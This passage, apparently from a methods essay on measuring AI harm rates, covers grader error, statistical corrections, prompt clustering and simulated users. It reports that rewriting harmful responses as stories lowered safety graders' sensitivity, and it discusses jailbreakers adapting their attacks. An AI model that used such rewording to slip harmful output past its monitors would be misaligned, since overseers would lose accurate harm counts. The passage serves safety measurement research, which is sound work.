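A grader that never changes can still create a composition effect. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless fiction and 0.02% of other harmless traffic. When fiction makes up 10% of traffic, false positives add 0.10 × 200 + 0.90 × 20 = 38 per 100,000 to the measured rate. When fiction grows to 20%, they add 0.20 × 200 + 0.80 × 20 = 56. The measured rate rises by 18 per 100,000 with no change in true harm.

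Replay doesn't correct this error, because the grader flags the old model's harmless fiction just as often. The replayed R(old, new) therefore rises by the same 18, and the split attributes the increase to users.

False positives cluster by topic in practice. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, found that the company's safety classifiers often flagged harmless requests for résumé advice, security-related programming questions, and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to detect users who treat the AI as an authority over them, but it also flagged conversations in which users made the AI call *them* "Master". This reversed role was the second most common of the five they found. If such role-play became more popular, the measured rate of deference to AI would rise.

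Sensitivity can also vary by topic. *Clio* found a group of requests for explicit content that the classifiers flagged too rarely. If such requests became more common, the measured composition effect would be smaller than the real one.

### A false response effect

Now suppose the prompts stay the same, but the new model's writing style causes the grader to wrongly flag more harmless responses, raising the false-positive rate from 0.02% to 0.05%. The measured response effect is about +30 per 100,000, even though the new model does no more harm than the old one.

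A grader can be equally accurate on two models and still create a difference between their measured harm rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems each produce harmful output half the time. The grader classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the measured harm rates are 60% and 46%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. The paper also cites a real case in which two different kinds of grader often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made that error with other models.

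*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a response's style affects safety graders. A language model rewrote each of 100 model responses, half of them harmful, as a list, a news item or a story. Human annotators gave the rewritten versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. With the story versions, one grader's sensitivity fell from 88% to 64%, and another's false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. The first change is 12 of the 50 harmful responses and the second is only three of the 50 harmless ones, so the evidence for missed harm is stronger than the evidence for false positives. If the true harm rate stayed the same, a fall in sensitivity from 88% to 64% would make the grader miss over a quarter of the harm it used to catch, and the model would look safer to the developer.

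A shift from refusing to answering may have a similar effect in the other direction. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a safety method sometimes raised the share of outputs that the grader Llama Guard called unsafe. One explanation it offers is that the method replaced flat refusals with harmless discussion of the topic, which Llama Guard flagged. The same problem is likely when a developer trains a model to refuse less.

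### Rewording the grader's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of a grading prompt affects the grader's labels. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labeled the same answers under 12 different prompts. Half of the prompts told it to assess each answer claim by claim, and the rest told it to give one overall judgment. Half of each group also gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

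DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 13.3% under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Among prompts with the same structure and framing, wording alone changed the rate by as much as 20.1 percentage points, which is most of that range. The third wording gave the highest rate in all four combinations of structure and framing, although Zhang considers the three wordings equivalent in meaning.

A developer who tidies up the grading prompt between two releases could see a large apparent response effect even if the outputs are identical. Using the same grading prompt for both releases removes that error, but the result still depends on which prompt is chosen. All six models answered the same requests, so any difference between two models' harm rates is a response effect. Depending on the grading prompt, GLM-5's rate ranged from 1.8 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 7.2 points above it.

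The instability was concentrated in copyright requests, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful. The rate moved by 39.6 points there and by at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which grader prompt was most accurate.

### Graders read prompts better than responses

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses human labels. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts, which GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered with content filters off. Annotators then rated each prompt and each response separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a four-step severity scale. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Of the 40 more severe responses, 32 followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe.

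Hu and colleagues then gave the same texts to two language-model graders. The table shows the results for harmful versus safe across all four categories, with the rates and false positives calculated from the paper's counts, precision and recall.

| Grader and text | True rate | Measured rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompts | 17.1% | 19.1% | 92% | 4.1% |
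| GPT-5, responses | 2.9% | 6.1% | 48% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompts | 17.1% | 19.2% | 86% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, responses | 2.9% | 2.4% | 32% | 1.5% |

Both graders caught most harmful prompts but missed at least half of the harmful responses. For GPT-5, precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell from 82% on prompts to 23% on responses. Its false-positive rate hardly changed, so most of that fall comes from harm being rarer in responses. The real difference in grader performance is that the graders caught a smaller share of harmful responses than of harmful prompts, and adding labeled examples to the grading prompt didn't close that gap.

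DeepSeek's measured harm rate for responses, 2.4%, is close to the true rate of 2.9% only because its errors nearly cancel. It missed 99 harmful labels and wrongly added about 74, so comparing only the two rates makes the grader look better than it is. A change in topics or style could easily stop the errors from cancelling.

About 47% of GPT-5's errors on responses involved educational or explanatory text, and 43% involved alarming words in a harmless context. More prompts about history homework could therefore create a false composition effect, and a model that explains more could create a false response effect. The graded texts were much riskier than ordinary traffic, so the error rates in the table aren't reliable estimates for a deployed service.

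### Regrade both periods

The first fix is to keep the outputs from both periods and label them all with one frozen grader, meaning the same weights, grading prompt and settings. If the old labels came from a different grader, running both graders on the same outputs measures how much of the change came from switching graders.

Williams and colleagues used the same GPT-5 graders for live and replayed outputs, so a change of grader is unlikely to have caused the remainder in the GPT-5 splits. They had to use recomputed GPT-5 scores for OpenAI's older test of difficult prompts because the graders had changed since GPT-5's original system card.

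### Correct for the errors that remain

A frozen grader can still make more mistakes on fiction or on the new model. Correcting for those takes human labels. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the first example this gives (0.00086 − 0.0005) / (0.9 − 0.0005), or 40 per 100,000. But the result depends heavily on the estimated false-positive rate. If the developer's estimate were 0.03% instead of 0.05%, the corrected rate would be 62 per 100,000, and if it were 0.08%, the corrected rate would be about 7. An estimate above 0.086% would make the corrected rate negative.

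The correction also fails when the grader finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in a customer-service agent, and in one set of conversations it flagged none. We can infer very little about the true rate when such a grader flags nothing.

Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the grader's average and adds the average error that humans find in a random sample:

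true rate ≈ [average grader label on all outputs] + [average of (human label − grader label) on the sample]

This uses the same idea as the combined estimator for logged conversations, with the grader in place of the regression. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when its labels are poor.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human-labeled sample has a different true rate from the outputs being measured. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, but they do not stay the same in the fiction example. With human labels from the first period, either method would subtract about 38 per 100,000 in both periods and leave the false increase of 18 per 100,000. To remove it, the developer has to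 correct fiction and everything else separately, or draw a new human-labeled sample from each period.

A grader's error rates can differ between models by enough to reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw labels from one grader put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models magnified the resulting error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

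### What the human labels cost

Measuring harm at these rates takes many human labels because nearly every output is harmless. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected grader saves the most labels when the true rate is near one half. At rates as low as these, it can be worse than having no grader. The table shows how many human labels would give a standard error of 4.5 per 100,000 in the first example, assuming the grader can label as many outputs as necessary. The figures come from standard variance formulas.

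| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Humans label a random sample, no grader | 200,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | about 330,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 270,000 |
| PPI++ | about 125,000 |
| Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs | about 23,000 |

At a minute per label, 200,000 labels take more than 3,300 hours, and 23,000 take about 380. A split needs at least three rates, or four to report both orders, and each category of harm needs its own labels.

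The last method needs the fewest labels because it puts them where they are most useful. About 1,400 go to flagged outputs, to remove false positives, and about 21,000 go to unflagged outputs, to find missed harm, which occurs only about 4 times in 100,000. A developer who can't label that many unflagged outputs can still label flagged outputs from each model and period. This gives the rate of harm the grader caught, but comparing those rates is fair only if the grader's sensitivity is the same for every model and period. Oversampling the unflagged outputs that a second, stricter grader flags would reduce the number of labels needed to find missed harm.

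Small tests can't establish a low false-positive rate. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-safety service, found no false positives in three categories with 115 to 118 harmless English texts each. That result is still consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 3.2%. Ruling out a rate of 0.05% or more by the same standard would take about 7,400 harmless texts with no false positives.

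### Report the split under several graders

A developer should recompute the split with several wordings of the grading prompt and at least one other grader model, then publish the range of results. Regrading stored outputs requires no new human labels. If the response effect changes sign, the developer can't yet say whether the new model is safer. Even if the sign stays the same, the graders may share a bias, such as a tendency to flag educational text.

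Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when these rates differ between models. Small effects need caution even when the rates don't clearly differ. On math questions, where the true difference between Gemma and Qwen was 0.3 points, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the grader judged the two models, but a correction that used the same error rates for both still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

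## Which users and kinds of prompt account for the composition effect?

In the chat example, the new prompts would have raised the old model's harm rate by 27 per 100,000 turns. Before adding protections, the developer needs to know which kinds of prompt produced that increase, and whether they came from new users or from existing users who changed their habits. To divide the 27 among kinds of prompt, the developer has to choose a reference rate, and that choice can determine whether a given kind appears to have raised or lowered the harm rate.

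### The reference rate

Each kind of prompt k contributes its change in share times the difference between its harm rate and a reference rate r:

contribution(k) = [p_new(k) − p_old(k)] · [h_old(k) − r]

Shares always add up to 100%, so their changes add up to zero (−0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05). Subtracting the same r from every harm rate therefore leaves the total at 27, but it changes what each kind contributes:

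| Reference rate | Work | Personal advice | Role-play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | +9 | +20 | +27 |
| Work's rate (10) | 0 | +7.5 | +19.5 | +27 |
| Old overall rate (42) | +6.4 | +2.7 | +17.9 | +27 |
| Role-play's rate (400) | +78 | −51 | 0 | +27 |

The best default reference for a harm rate is the old overall rate, here 42. A kind of prompt then makes a positive contribution if it is riskier than average and its share grew, or safer than average and its share shrank. Work prompts were safer than average, so their decline adds 6.4. With a reference rate of zero, the same decline seems to have lowered the harm rate, because the calculation subtracts the few harmful outputs from the lost work prompts without accounting for the riskier prompts that replaced them. Using role-play's own rate as the reference gives the odd result that role-play contributed nothing, even though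 its share doubled.

Economists call this the omitted-category problem. An Oaxaca-Blinder regression with an intercept can't also estimate a separate effect for every category, so the analyst leaves one out. Each remaining coefficient is then a difference from the omitted category, whose rate serves as r. In the pay data that Fortin and colleagues analyze, 23.7% of men and 12.0% of women worked in manufacturing. That difference accounts for 0.011 of the gap in log wages if the omitted category is education, health and public administration, but 0.004 if it is the group that includes construction and transport. All industries together contribute 0.017 either way. Studies of pay across industries usually measure each industry's pay against the employment-weighted average, which corresponds to using 42 as r in the chat example.

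The choice of omitted category matters more for the part of the gap due to pay scales. Changing it moves the contribution of industry from −0.092 to +0.014, because some of that contribution shifts into the intercept. An analyst of prompts can avoid this problem by comparing the two models' harm rates directly for each kind of prompt.

Another approach is to ask what would have happened if role-play hadn't grown. *A Generalized Counterfactual Approach to Decomposing Differences Between Populations* (Sudharsanan and Bijlsma, 2019) defines a factor's contribution as the part of a difference that disappears when both groups have the same distribution of that factor. It recommends a distribution that makes practical sense, which here means holding role-play at 5% rather than removing it.

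If role-play had stayed at 5%, with work and advice filling the gap in proportion, R(old, new) would have been 50.6 instead of 69, so the growth of role-play added 18.4. The same calculation gives +23.6 for the decline of work and −2.3 for the growth of advice. The figure for advice is negative because the prompts that would have replaced it include more role-play. The three figures add up to 39.7 rather than the total of 27 because each assumes a different replacement. They are useful for judging a single protection, but they don't break down the total.

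### New users or changed habits

The developer can divide the same 27 by user. Let S_old and S_new be the old model's harm rates on the prompts that continuing users sent before and after the change. Let N be its rate on newcomers' prompts, which make up a share n of the new traffic, and L its rate on the prompts of people who left, which made up a share l of the old traffic. Then

R(old, new) − R(old, old) = [S_new − S_old] + n · [N − S_new] + l · [S_old − L]

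Suppose the rate for continuing users rose from 44 to 47. Newcomers send 40% of the new prompts, at a rate of 102, and users who left sent 20% of the old prompts, at a rate of 34. Continuing users' changed habits then contribute 3, newcomers contribute 0.4 × (102 − 47) = 22, and departures contribute 0.2 × (44 − 34) = 2.

All of these rates are for the old model, so the developer has to estimate N and S_new or measure them by replay. The habits term includes any change the new model caused in what people ask. It can also be nonzero when nobody's requests have changed, because some continuing users may have become more active than others.

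### What 12,000 Bing Copilot users did

No published study appears to have split a harm rate this way, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured how users' habits changed on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. They collected all 812,650 conversations that 11,905 users had between April and September 2024. To find people who were probably new, they excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from all new users to track how the population changed.

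Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. Requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, and requests to gather information for a larger task rose from 12.7% to 19.2%.

Individual users changed much less than the population did. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days. Sentence length, their measure of complexity, rose by 6–10%, and the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the user's task rose by 0–2%. The corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

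Trends for individual users sometimes ran opposite to the population trend. The average number of messages per conversation rose in the population but fell over time for people who used the chatbot on 11 to 25 days. An analyst who saw only the population trend would have wrongly concluded that these users were having longer conversations.

The explanation is that later users differed from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson checked this with people who were active on only one to four days and so had little time to develop new habits. Among them, those who started later differed from those who started earlier in the same direction as the population trend. Continuing users barely changed, which makes a change in the product a less likely cause, because it should have affected them too.

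The threefold difference compares the sizes of two trends, in a sample that was chosen to include far more heavy users than ordinary traffic does. It therefore doesn't mean that habits account for a third of a composition effect. The comparison also somewhat favors the population trend, because someone who joined in August had only two months to change.

Stable averages are also weak evidence about rare harms. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that different users' changes may cancel each other out. At a harm rate of 42 per 100,000, a few people whose conversations became much more dangerous could produce most of a composition effect without visibly changing average sentence length.

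A gap between experienced and new users isn't good evidence that individuals changed, because the two groups may have differed from the start. On Bing Copilot, heavy users already differed from light users in their earliest conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced Claude users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often, which it attributes partly to habits and strategies they have developed. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026), people with at least six months' experience still did better after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and use case. But people who do well with Claude may also be more likely to keep using it.

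### Who is in WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat-4.8M, a larger, later version of the public conversation collection. Its users most resembled Bing Copilot's heaviest users. Among people active on at most ten days, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% on Bing Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%, respectively.

Templated conversations make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M, by Hicke and Tomlinson's count. They counted a conversation as templated if its first 500 characters appeared in at least 100 conversations. One template, which sets up a chatbot called Zexy for a gaming group, accounts for 6.27% of the collection.

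Someone starting or stopping a script can look like a composition effect. An analyst using WildChat should treat each large template as its own kind of prompt and check whether the result holds without it. Most of the largest templates appeared after September 2024, so earlier versions of WildChat are probably less affected.

WildChat's users also differ a great deal from one another. In Seegmiller and Preum's fine-tuning experiment, mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons on average, but 88% when the mismatch was between groups of users, sorted by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. The user therefore seems to matter a lot, though heavy users who repeat one template could explain part of this result.

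### Shapley values over a causal graph

A developer may have many features for each prompt, such as the user's country, the topic, the language and the message length. These features change together, so the contribution of each can depend on the order in which the analyst changes them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by extending Shapley averaging from two factors to many.

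They developed the method to explain why a prediction model makes larger errors in a new setting. To apply it to harm rates, the analyst would replace the error with the harm label. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences.
2. Treat each variable's distribution, given the variables that point to it, as a separate factor that may have changed.
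3. For every combination of factors, reweight the old data to estimate the average error if only those factors had changed.
4. Credit each factor with its average effect over all the orders in which the factors could change.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on patients from the American Midwest, after removing some of the older ones, and applied it to patients from the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the rise shrank by 36.6%. This supports the finding that age mattered, but it doesn't confirm the 29.5%, because the true share due to age is unknown.

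The result also depends on which way the arrow in the graph points. Suppose casual users grow from 20% to 40% of traffic, and a quarter of their prompts are role-play in both periods. Nobody else does role-play, so its share of all prompts doubles from 5% to 10%. Suppose also that harm depends only on whether a prompt is role-play. The method then attributes the whole composition effect to the change in users if the arrow runs from the type of user to the kind of prompt, and to the change in prompts if it runs the other way. The first graph is more sensible because people decide what to ask, and it correctly shows that casual users' habits didn't change.

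The graph's arrows are much harder to draw between features of a single message, because a user chooses the topic, tone and language together and there is no obvious reason to put tone before topic. The method also requires every variable in the graph to be observed, but logs don't record users' intentions. And because the analyst multiplies weights for several factors, a few old prompts can easily dominate the estimate.

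Zhang and colleagues treat an entire image as one variable to avoid drawing arrows within high-dimensional data. An analyst could treat an entire prompt the same way, but the method would then return the composition and response effects without dividing either into parts.

### A hierarchical method without a known graph

The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) requires much less causal knowledge. The analyst only has to separate baseline variables, such as a patient's age and sex, from the remaining features, such as diagnoses. For prompts, the baseline could be the type of user, and the remaining features could be the topic, language and tone. The composition effect then has one part from the change in the mix of users and another from the change in the prompts each type of user sends.

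The method next scores how well each remaining feature explains the second part. Let Δ(w) be the change in harm rate for user type w when all the remaining features shift, and Δ_s(w) the change when the analyst assumes that only the features in set s shifted and the others followed from them as before. The score for s is

v(s) = 1 − average of [Δ_s(w) − Δ(w)]² / average of Δ(w)²

A score of 1 means that a shift in those features fully explains the differences between user types. Shapley averaging then divides the credit among individual features. The analyst must still hypothesize how the other features respond to that shift, but can use the score to check whether the hypothesis fits the data.

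Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the patients' characteristics. The averages of nearly every variable differed significantly between the two groups, so comparing averages did little to narrow down the cause. The method gave the highest scores to two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

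The scores are shares of variation, so they can't replace the contributions in the chat example. If a shift in topics raised the harm rate for students and lowered it by the same amount for an equally large group of professionals, topic could score 1 while adding nothing to the overall rate.

The method also needs many errors to learn from. The general patient data had 3,750 records, and at 70% accuracy, about 1,125 of the predictions were wrong. At the old model's harm rate of 42 per 100,000, collecting as many harmful outputs would take about 2.7 million graded turns. The method requires overlap too, and Feng and colleagues say text must first be reduced to a short embedding or a set of interpretable concepts.

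### Letting a language model define the kinds of prompt

A language model can assign categories such as topic and purpose to far more conversations than people can. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini sort conversations into nine purposes and 30 subject areas. An earlier study that used similar instructions found moderate to good agreement between GPT-4 and humans, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 for purpose and 0.70 for subject (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

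Some categories are less reliable. When Hicke and Tomlinson checked the labels for whether the chatbot had completed the task, kappa between the model and the two human annotators was only 0.29 and 0.12. The humans also disagreed with each other (kappa was 0.25), often because the user had said something like "Hi" and there was no task to complete.

A developer who doesn't want to choose the categories in advance can have a language model summarize each prompt, group similar summaries into clusters and name the clusters. The developer should cluster the prompts from both periods together, because the shares aren't comparable if each period has its own clusters. The developer should then use the same model and instructions to assign every prompt to a cluster.

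Using too many clusters also makes each cluster's harm rate unreliable. A log of 200,000 old turns contains about 84 harmful outputs, so 30 clusters would have fewer than three each on average. Broader clusters give steadier rates but can hide a shift within a cluster.

The summaries should describe only what the model received, not the reply being graded. Suppose a cluster contains conversations in which "the assistant encourages a delusion", and the grader labels all of those replies harmful. If a new model doubles the number of such replies, the cluster's share doubles while its harm rate stays at 100%. The whole increase would then count as a composition effect, even though the users' prompts hadn't changed. Hicke and Tomlinson told their classifier to judge purpose by the user's query and not necessarily by the chatbot's response, although it could read both.

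### Why the harm labels should stay out of sight

Clusters based only on prompts can still bias the result if the analyst chooses them after seeing which outputs were harmful. Suppose every kind of prompt has the same true harm rate of 40 per 100,000, and the analyst divides 200,000 old turns into 100 equal clusters. The expected number of harmful outputs per cluster is 0.8, but about five clusters will have three or more by chance. If those five contain 16 of the 80 harmful outputs, their combined rate will appear to be 160 per 100,000, compared with about 34 for the rest.

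Suppose the analyst labels those five clusters "high-risk prompts", and their share of traffic happens to double from 5% to 10%. The split gives a composition effect of 0.05 × (160 − 34) ≈ +6.3. In the new period, the rate in the five clusters returns to about 40, so the split also gives a response effect of −6.3. The analyst would wrongly report that riskier prompts arrived and that the new model handled them better, when neither the risk nor the model's behavior had changed.

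The remedy is to find the clusters with one part of the data and measure their harm rates with another. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* to find groups for which a prediction model has become much less accurate. They decide in advance on the smallest group and smallest change worth detecting, search for candidate groups in one part of the data and test them on the rest. In the 100-cluster example, the five chosen clusters would have a rate of about 40 in the second part, and the false effects would disappear apart from ordinary sampling error. However, each step has fewer harmful outputs to work with.

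Singh and colleagues also show why an analyst should investigate a group before acting on it. When they moved a readmission model from one hospital to another, its overall accuracy fell by 6.1%, but an apparent shift in patients' characteristics lowered accuracy by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The shift came mainly from the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the shift no longer caused a significant drop in any group. Sudden growth in one cluster of prompts could likewise come from a change in logging, and reading a sample of the prompts is a quick way to check.

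## What if the model changes what people ask?

Splitting a change in harm rate into a composition effect and a response effect assumes that the prompts and the model can change separately. In the chat example, R(old, new) was 69 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns. But if people ask the new questions because of the new model, they would have sent a different mix of prompts had the old model stayed in place. The release would then have caused part of the composition effect of 27.

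### Prompts as a consequence of the model

When economists decompose a difference, they usually assume there are no general-equilibrium effects, meaning that changing one part of an economy leaves the other parts unchanged. Fortin and colleagues describe a related problem, in which women who expect employers to discriminate against them may invest differently in education. A decomposition would count the resulting pay difference as a difference in workers' characteristics, even though discrimination caused it. The part attributed to pay scales therefore omits any effect discrimination had through education.

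A new language model can change the prompts it receives in at least three ways. If it is good at playing characters, it may attract people who want role-play. Someone who gets a useful answer about a rash may start asking it about their medication too. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working will probably write another one.

Replay still measures the response effect, but the developer can no longer attribute the whole composition effect to users or to events in the world.

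### An experiment that assigned the model at random

The clearest evidence comes from image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) asked 1,893 people to write prompts that would reproduce a target image as closely as possible. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which model they were using. They had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus.

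People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, and their images were closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity score. The researchers then ran each group's prompts through the other group's model. The table shows the gains over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | Prompts by DALL-E 3 users |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
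| DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Changing the model while keeping the old prompts accounts for 51% of the gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute about 48% to people adapting their prompts. (The shares don't add up to 100% because the estimates come from separate regressions.)

This split depends on the order of the changes. The new prompts account for half the gain when their effect is measured on DALL-E 3. If the prompts change first, while the model is still DALL-E 2, they account for 0.0020, or about 12% of the gain, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the model accounts for the other 88%. The longer prompts helped only when the model could use the extra detail.

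In a second experiment, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short written brief, with no target to match. Their prompts were again about 25% longer with DALL-E 3. This time the model accounted for 92.7% of the gain. The adapted prompts accounted for 7.2%, which was not statistically significant. A language model judged the logos because human raters disagreed too much to be a reliable standard. The prompts changed by a similar amount in both experiments, but the change mattered much more in the first, so a developer can't infer a composition effect from how much the prompts have changed.

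### What carries over to harm

The same design can be used to study harm rates, but the percentages don't apply to them. Jahani and colleagues measured average quality, whereas a harm rate depends on rare failures. They also recruited participants before assigning the models, so a better model couldn't attract different people. Neither model had access to earlier prompts, so effects that build up over a conversation couldn't occur. The experiment also covered only one upgrade and less than half an hour of learning.

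Copying an image probably resembles a deliberate attack more than it resembles ordinary chat. The attacker also has a fixed goal and can see whether each attempt came closer. Suppose the success rates of jailbreaks are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Attacks written for the old model | Attacks written for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 8% |
| New model | 5% | 25% |

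A test before release would use the old attacks and show an improvement of 25 percentage points. Once attackers have adapted, a replay of their new attacks would show that the new model is worse by 17 points. Both response effects are correct for the attacks used. But attackers' success rate has fallen by 5 points, from 30% to 25%, so the release made the service slightly safer. Neither replay gives a figure close to 5 points because attackers wrote each set of attacks for one particular model.

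### A conversation of two turns

Within a conversation, the model's reply can change the user's next prompt. Suppose many users begin by saying that a neighbor is spying on them. The model either challenges or endorses the belief. The user's second message may then escalate, for example by asking how to confront the neighbor, or it may not. For simplicity, we count harm only in the model's second reply and assume it occurs only after an escalating message. These numbers are invented too.

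| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| First replies that endorse the belief | 20% | 40% |
| Users who escalate after an endorsement | 50% | 50% |
| Users who escalate after a challenge | 10% | 10% |
| All second messages that escalate | 18% | 26% |
| Harmful replies to escalating messages | 4% | 3% |
| Harmful second replies overall | 0.72% | 0.78% |

The new model handles an escalating message better, but it also causes more of them. In percentage points, its effect on the second reply is

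total effect = direct effect + effect through later prompts

+0.06 = 0.18 × (3 − 4) + (0.26 − 0.18) × 3 = −0.18 + 0.24

Replaying the old model's conversations through the new one measures only the direct effect, −0.18, because it keeps the prefixes fixed. A developer who relied on this replay would conclude that the new model reduces harm in second replies by a quarter, when it slightly increases harm. OpenAI's deployment simulation has the same limitation.

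"Later prompts" here means whole prefixes, which include everything in the conversation before a reply. In a real conversation, the second term would therefore also include any direct effect of the model's first reply on its second. For example, a model that has already endorsed a belief may be less likely to challenge it later.

### Why simulated users are needed

To estimate the effect through later prompts, the developer needs to know what each user would have written after the new model's first reply. The log contains only what users wrote after the old model's reply, and those messages may make no sense as answers to a different reply.

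The logs can sometimes provide a rough substitute. In the neighbor example, the analyst needs only the shares of users who escalate after an endorsement and after a challenge, and the old model gave both kinds of reply. But the old model may have endorsed milder or more plausible suspicions, so the analyst has to compare users who began with similar messages. This won't work if the new model's endorsements are much warmer than any in the logs.

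Before release, the usual alternative is to have another language model play the user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for instance, uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the user in conversations of up to six turns. The simulator and its instructions are the same for every model tested, but the simulator's messages depend on the model's replies. Differences between models can therefore include the effect of their replies on later prompts, provided the simulated user reacts as a person would.

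### How far can simulated users be trusted?

A simulator can match real users on average and still miss this effect. For example, simulated users might escalate 18% of the time whether the first reply is an endorsement or a challenge. If real users also escalate 18% of the time with the old model, the simulator matches them there. But its users escalate at the same rate with the new model, so the effect through later prompts disappears and the simulated total effect is −0.18 points instead of +0.06.

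Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found a real case much like this. The study took WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. It compared the user's actual next message with messages that language models wrote for the same conversation. The table shows how often the real and simulated users disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position.

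| Author of the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Luna pushed back at the same rate after both kinds of reply. It objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user Luna was playing. When the assistant endorsed an incorrect position, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, while real users did so 12% of the time. A simulated user like this would keep correcting an assistant that endorses delusions, which is nearly the opposite of what the developer needs to test.

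The comparison depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often wrote something like "I meant...", which Huang counted separately, though about half of those messages seemed to be insistence worded differently. Counting half of them as pushback reduces Luna's shortfall in sensitivity from 12 percentage points to about 5, and counting all of them removes it. The labels also came from language models. The two Claude models in the table were tested on only about 200 conversations, but Opus is an example of a simulator that reacts to the assistant's stance while pushing back far too often overall.

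Correcting a simulator's average behavior doesn't necessarily correct its reactions. When Huang showed Luna examples of real users' replies, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to theirs, but it still hardly distinguished challenges from endorsements. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports a similar failure in sales conversations. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced its average error in engagement from +0.24 to −0.04, but it then lost interest whichever customer it played, which made it too resistant when playing people who had bought something. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that realism was only weakly related to accuracy in estimating the effects of interventions, and that improving realism could make those estimates less accurate.

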